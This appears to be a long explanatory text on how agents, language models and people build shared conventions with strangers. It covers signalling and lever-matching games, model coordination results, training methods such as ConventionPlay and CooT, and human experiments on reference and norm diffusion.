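In some tasks, agents cannot rely on any code they learned in training when they play with a stranger. In OvercookedV2's Test-Time Protocol layouts, for example, the cooks have only free signals and feedback on correct deliveries, so strangers have to build a code after they meet. A fixed policy can do this because its history soon includes signals, guesses and results.

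### Building a code from feedback

Hayler and colleagues turned Cat and Dog into a ten-round game called Ad-Hoc Conventions. In each round one of two levers, blue or red, is correct, and only Alice knows which. She can show Bob a square or a circle without losing points, or give up 5 points to reveal the correct lever. Bob then either picks a lever, which earns 10 points if it is correct and −10 if it isn't, or bails out for 0.5 points. He learns the correct lever at the end of the round, and both players see the reward.

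Suppose the lever is blue, Alice shows a square, and Bob picks red. They lose 10 points, but both now know that they read the square differently. Whether they succeed in the next round depends on whether one, both, or neither of them changes how they use the square.

| Alice | Bob | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her code | Keeps his code | Wrong again |
| Keeps her code | Swaps | Right |
| Swaps | Keeps his code | Right |
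| Swaps | Swaps | Wrong again |

If Alice always keeps her code and Bob learns it, they score 100 when his first guess is right and 80 when it is wrong, an average of 90. Bob does slightly better by bailing out in the first round and waiting for the feedback, which brings the total to 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5. Revealing the lever every round earns only 50. In a one-round game, strangers should still reveal it, but with two rounds, learning the code is slightly better, at 10.5 points to 10.

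This plan works only if the players agree on who keeps their convention and who learns the other's. Alice could just as well adapt to Bob, so the choice of who adapts is itself a convention. If both swap after every failure, or neither ever swaps, they stay mismatched and score −100 each time. Boutilier's learners got stuck this way when both changed sides after missing each other.

Tossing a coin gets round the problem. If Bob swaps with probability ½ after each failure, there is an even chance that exactly one player changes, whatever Alice does. The expected number of failures in ten rounds is then

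½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … + 1/2¹⁰ ≈ 1

Bob therefore averages about 80 points with any Alice who sticks to a code once it works. That is 10 points less than with agreed roles, but he needs no prior agreement. Finding a shared code takes longer with more levers and signals, because there are more possible codes and each round tests only one signal.

### When both partners give way

Permuted Levers, another game from Hayler and colleagues, has the same difficulty, though there is no secret to signal. Two players choose among five levers at the same time, for ten rounds, and earn 1 point whenever they match. Each player has a private numbering, so lever 1 for one may be lever 4 for the other. After a miss, a player can keep its lever or switch to the one its partner chose. If both switch, they miss again.

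Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that starts with lever 1 in its own numbering. After a miss, it moves to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays. When two copies miss in the first round, each sees the other on a higher number, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on lever 1, so both stay where they are for the rest of the game. They succeed only if their first choices match, which has a one-in-five chance and would give an average score of 2. Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 in self-play and scored nothing in 79% of games.

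DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that does better with the Opus program than with its own copy. It always moves to its partner's last lever after a miss, so two copies would trade levers forever. When it plays with the Opus program, the two trade levers once, then the Opus program stays and the DeepSeek program joins it, so they match by the third round.

Self-driving cars can have this problem too. Hayler and colleagues based a third game on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers who are willing to go first, but two cars that both yield get stuck.

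### How language models choose their signals

The November 2026 study tested language models as text agents, which choose each move after reading a description of the game and what has happened so far, and as code agents, which write a program for both roles before play begins. Hayler and colleagues report failure rates for nine games. In five of them (Cat and Dog, two ten-round versions of it, and two small card games), one player needs a fact that only the other knows. In the other four, the main uncertainty is what the partner will do.

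The table shows average scores for code agents from five models in the ten-round games. In the second version, Alice presses one of two buttons, and a hidden random rule determines which shape each button shows. Alice can't see the shape and Bob can't see the button.

| Game | Self-play | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
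| With hidden link between buttons and shapes | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |

In the first version, programs written by different models scored about half of the 50 points they could have earned by always revealing the lever. Many of them relied on the names of the shapes and levers. Grok 4.1 Fast paired shapes with levers in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro paired them in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. Both codes ignored earlier rounds, so together the two programs would get all ten rounds wrong, although the feedback could have corrected them after the first.

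In the second version, names don't help because neither player knows which shape a button will show. The programs have to learn from feedback, and those written by different models did about twice as well as in the first version. Their average was 25.5 with a standard error of 14, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The names in the first version may have led the models to choose codes that seemed too obvious to need checking, which would explain the improvement.

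Some programs still used incompatible methods of learning. Gemini's receiver skips the first guess and treats Alice's first signal as referring to the first lever. Grok's sender spends the first two rounds pressing the buttons in a fixed order, regardless of the lever. A Gemini receiver would therefore misinterpret Grok's first signal half the time.

Text agents did well in the first version when they played with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 82.7. When their prompts included the written principle against arbitrary conventions, both scored exactly 50, because they revealed the lever in every round instead of building a code.

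#### Newer models and more reasoning

Hayler and colleagues also had three newer models play Alice in the one-round Cat and Dog game at different levels of reasoning effort, and measured how often the models chose the grounded signal of removing the barrier.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

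None of the three bailed out, so they used the light the rest of the time. More reasoning made all three more likely to choose the grounded signal, but GPT-5.6 Sol still chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which removed the barrier in about 75% of cases. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the smaller models more often imagined a convention that their partner would share.

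Gemini's behavior seems to have changed between versions. Gemini 3 Pro used the light, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, across four partners, which is the score it would get by removing the barrier every time.

Showing models examples of good coordination in other games did not reliably help. When the prompt stated the principle instead, every pairing of four models scored 5.

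Language models can also bring human conventions into a game. In a reduced version of Hanabi with one life, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable red card, but the hint also applied to a yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 followed the convention, used by many experienced human players, that a partner hints only at cards worth playing. It played the yellow card and lost the game.

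### Watching a group before joining it

An agent can avoid some of this trial and error if it has seen how its future partners behave. Lerer and Peysakhovich developed an early method for this, observationally augmented self-play. The agent still trains with simulated partners, but the training also rewards policies that agree with a few recorded actions by the real group. In simplified form, it maximises

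J(π) + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum covers the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, and λ sets their weight.

Only a few recordings are needed because they only have to show which convention the group uses, and the agent learns how to carry it out through self-play. In a traffic game, ten agents drove to their goals on a grid, and each could see only nearby cars. In ordinary training runs, the agents settled on driving either on the left or on the right. Twenty recorded actions, two per driver, were enough to guide a new agent to its group's side of the road. An agent that only imitated those actions did not learn to drive well.

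Two of the three test environments hid information. In one, drivers had a limited view. The other was a signalling game in which a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send any of 20 symbols to a listener. There are 6,840 ways (20 × 19 × 18) to give each landmark its own symbol, but one recorded signal for each landmark would be enough to identify the group's code. Imitation was enough to train a speaker, but a listener also had to learn to navigate, so it needed self-play as well.

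In the third environment, a hunting game, the recordings led agents to a better convention than self-play did. Two players could each collect plants for 1 point or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting earns no points unless the partner hunts too. With recordings of a hunter, agents often learned to hunt and scored more than pairs trained together without the recordings.

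The method works only if the group has a stable convention that designers can record in advance. The agent learns that convention during training, so the method does not solve the case where two strangers must build a code as they play.

### Probing for a better convention

Many methods train an agent with a pool of partners that each follow one fixed convention. The agent learns to follow whatever its partner does, even if the partner could have switched to something better. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, published in October, add partners that can adapt, but only to some conventions. Their method has four steps:

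1. Train 30 to 40 agents by self-play and test every pair.
2. Group agents with similar cross-play scores, and treat each group as a convention.
3. Train adaptive partners, each of which learns to play with two or more of the groups but never with all of them.
4. Train the main agent with both the original agents and the adaptive partners.

At first the main agent can't tell which kind of partner it has, so it learns to try a valuable convention for a few steps and switch to its partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow. This tests the partner, as a handshake does, but if the partner fails the test, the agent adapts instead of refusing to cooperate.

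Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. In a matrix game, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In a rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five routes. The table compares ConventionPlay, with groups formed by its clustering method, with the best earlier method in each case. Scores are percentages of each task's range when every convention has a different payoff.

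| Task | Fixed partners, best earlier method | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best earlier method | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise ConventionPlay's results as a 10–50% gain with adaptive partners and a 0–5% loss with fixed ones when conventions differ in value. The loss comes from probing. With a partner fixed on the worst convention in the matrix game, ConventionPlay agents took three to six steps to adopt it, while most others took one to three. Some losses were larger than 5%. When only some of Task-Relay's routes differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best earlier method.

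In Task-Relay, two followers can also fail to coordinate because each waits for the other to commit to a route. In a version where all the routes were equally valuable, agents trained with a form of Cui and colleagues' k-level reasoning scored 87.6 with fixed partners but only 8.6 with adaptive ones. ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both kinds of partner.

In these tests, the main unknown is the partner rather than the state of the world. The rendezvous game hides the partner's position, but neither player has private information that the other needs. An agent can therefore look for a better convention by trying one and watching how its partner responds. If the convention were a secret code, the agent would also need feedback to know whether its partner had understood.

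### Adapting over several games

Some agents keep a record of earlier games with the same partner. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a Coordination Transformer, a network of the type used in language models, to learn from such a record. Its training data came from 36 pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent had a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and the other had learned the best response to it. The network receives the last five games and the current situation, and predicts what the best-responding agent would do. It adapts during play through the changing record, without updating its parameters.

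In five Overcooked kitchens, CooT averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 56.3 for the best alternative. It improved over the first 15 games with a partner. In Coordination Ring, however, it scored 38.3, while one of the older methods scored 41.1.

To test how CooT adapts to a sudden change, Wang and colleagues switched its partner in Coordination Ring. They used three types of partner: one that preferred to keep moving, one that preferred to stand still and one that avoided picking up dishes. The table shows how many games CooT needed to reach its usual score with the new partner.

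| Switch between | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and still | 6 | 5 |
| Moving and dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still and dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

CooT took an average of 3.67 games to recover after a switch. The slowest recoveries took about as long as replacing the whole five-game record, which contains only the new partner by the sixth game after a switch. Keeping more than five games worsened CooT's overall performance, probably because old games became misleading as the agent adapted.

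CooT also worked well with people. Thirty-six participants played eight games in a row with each of four agents, and half preferred CooT. Participants averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent.

As in ConventionPlay, the hidden information is about the partner. The cooks can see the kitchen, but CooT has to infer its partner's preferences. This takes several games, whereas agents in zero-shot coordination play only one together.

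### How people adjust to new partners

People readily build private codes but don't expect strangers to know them. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out. As in a signalling game, the listener can't see which picture is the target. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". Listeners who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand the short version.

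In a 1992 experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark, a new listener took over after six rounds. Speakers went back to longer descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time. Until the new pair had a shorter code, the speakers could rely on ordinary English, a convention the new listener already shared. A player in Ad-Hoc Conventions who always reveals the lever also uses a safe option, but never moves on to a more efficient code.

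The reset is only partial when people meet several partners from the same group. Nicolas Fay and colleagues had groups of eight people play a drawing game in pairs, repeatedly changing partners. People returned to detailed drawings with their first few new partners, but later they increasingly began with the simplified drawings that had worked before. The evidence is limited because the experiment had only four groups.

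Hawkins and colleagues explain both patterns with a model that learns at two levels. A person keeps a separate belief about what each partner means by a word, and a general belief about what people in the community mean by it. A few exchanges can change the belief about a partner. The general belief changes only as several partners use the word in the same way, and the person starts from it when meeting the next stranger. Agents that carry over one code to every partner lack this distinction.

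#### Pairs with different norms

*Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) reports an experiment, run in September 2025, on what happens when people bring different conventions to the same task. Two players choose among up to six parking spots with different colours and prices. If they choose the same spot, both pay a high price. If they choose different spots of the same colour, each gets a discount. Both can see all the spots, so only the partner's next choice and the norm the partner has learned are hidden.

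Each participant first learned one of three norms that earlier pairs had invented. In one norm, the players found the cheapest spot whose colour appeared at least twice. One player took that spot, the other took the next cheapest of the same colour, and they swapped roles each round. Participants had to predict the earlier pair's choices correctly before they could continue. The 674 pairs then played 16 rounds, and some could chat for up to five minutes after the first eight. The table shows how many pairs ended up using a norm that at least one of them had learned.

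| Norms learned | No chat | Chat halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 24% | 59% |
| Different | 11% | 52% |

Talking mattered more than starting with the same norm. When players could chat, the gap between pairs with the same norm and pairs with different norms was not statistically significant. Without a chat, even most pairs with the same norm failed to keep it. The norms were hard to follow, and players may also have been unsure which of them should take the cheapest spot first.

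Among pairs that performed well without chat, 38% of those with different norms built a simpler convention, compared with 9% of those with the same norm. Yu and Thompson identified two such conventions. In both, the same player takes the better spot every time instead of alternating. The players no longer need to keep track of turns, but one of them always gets the worse spot.
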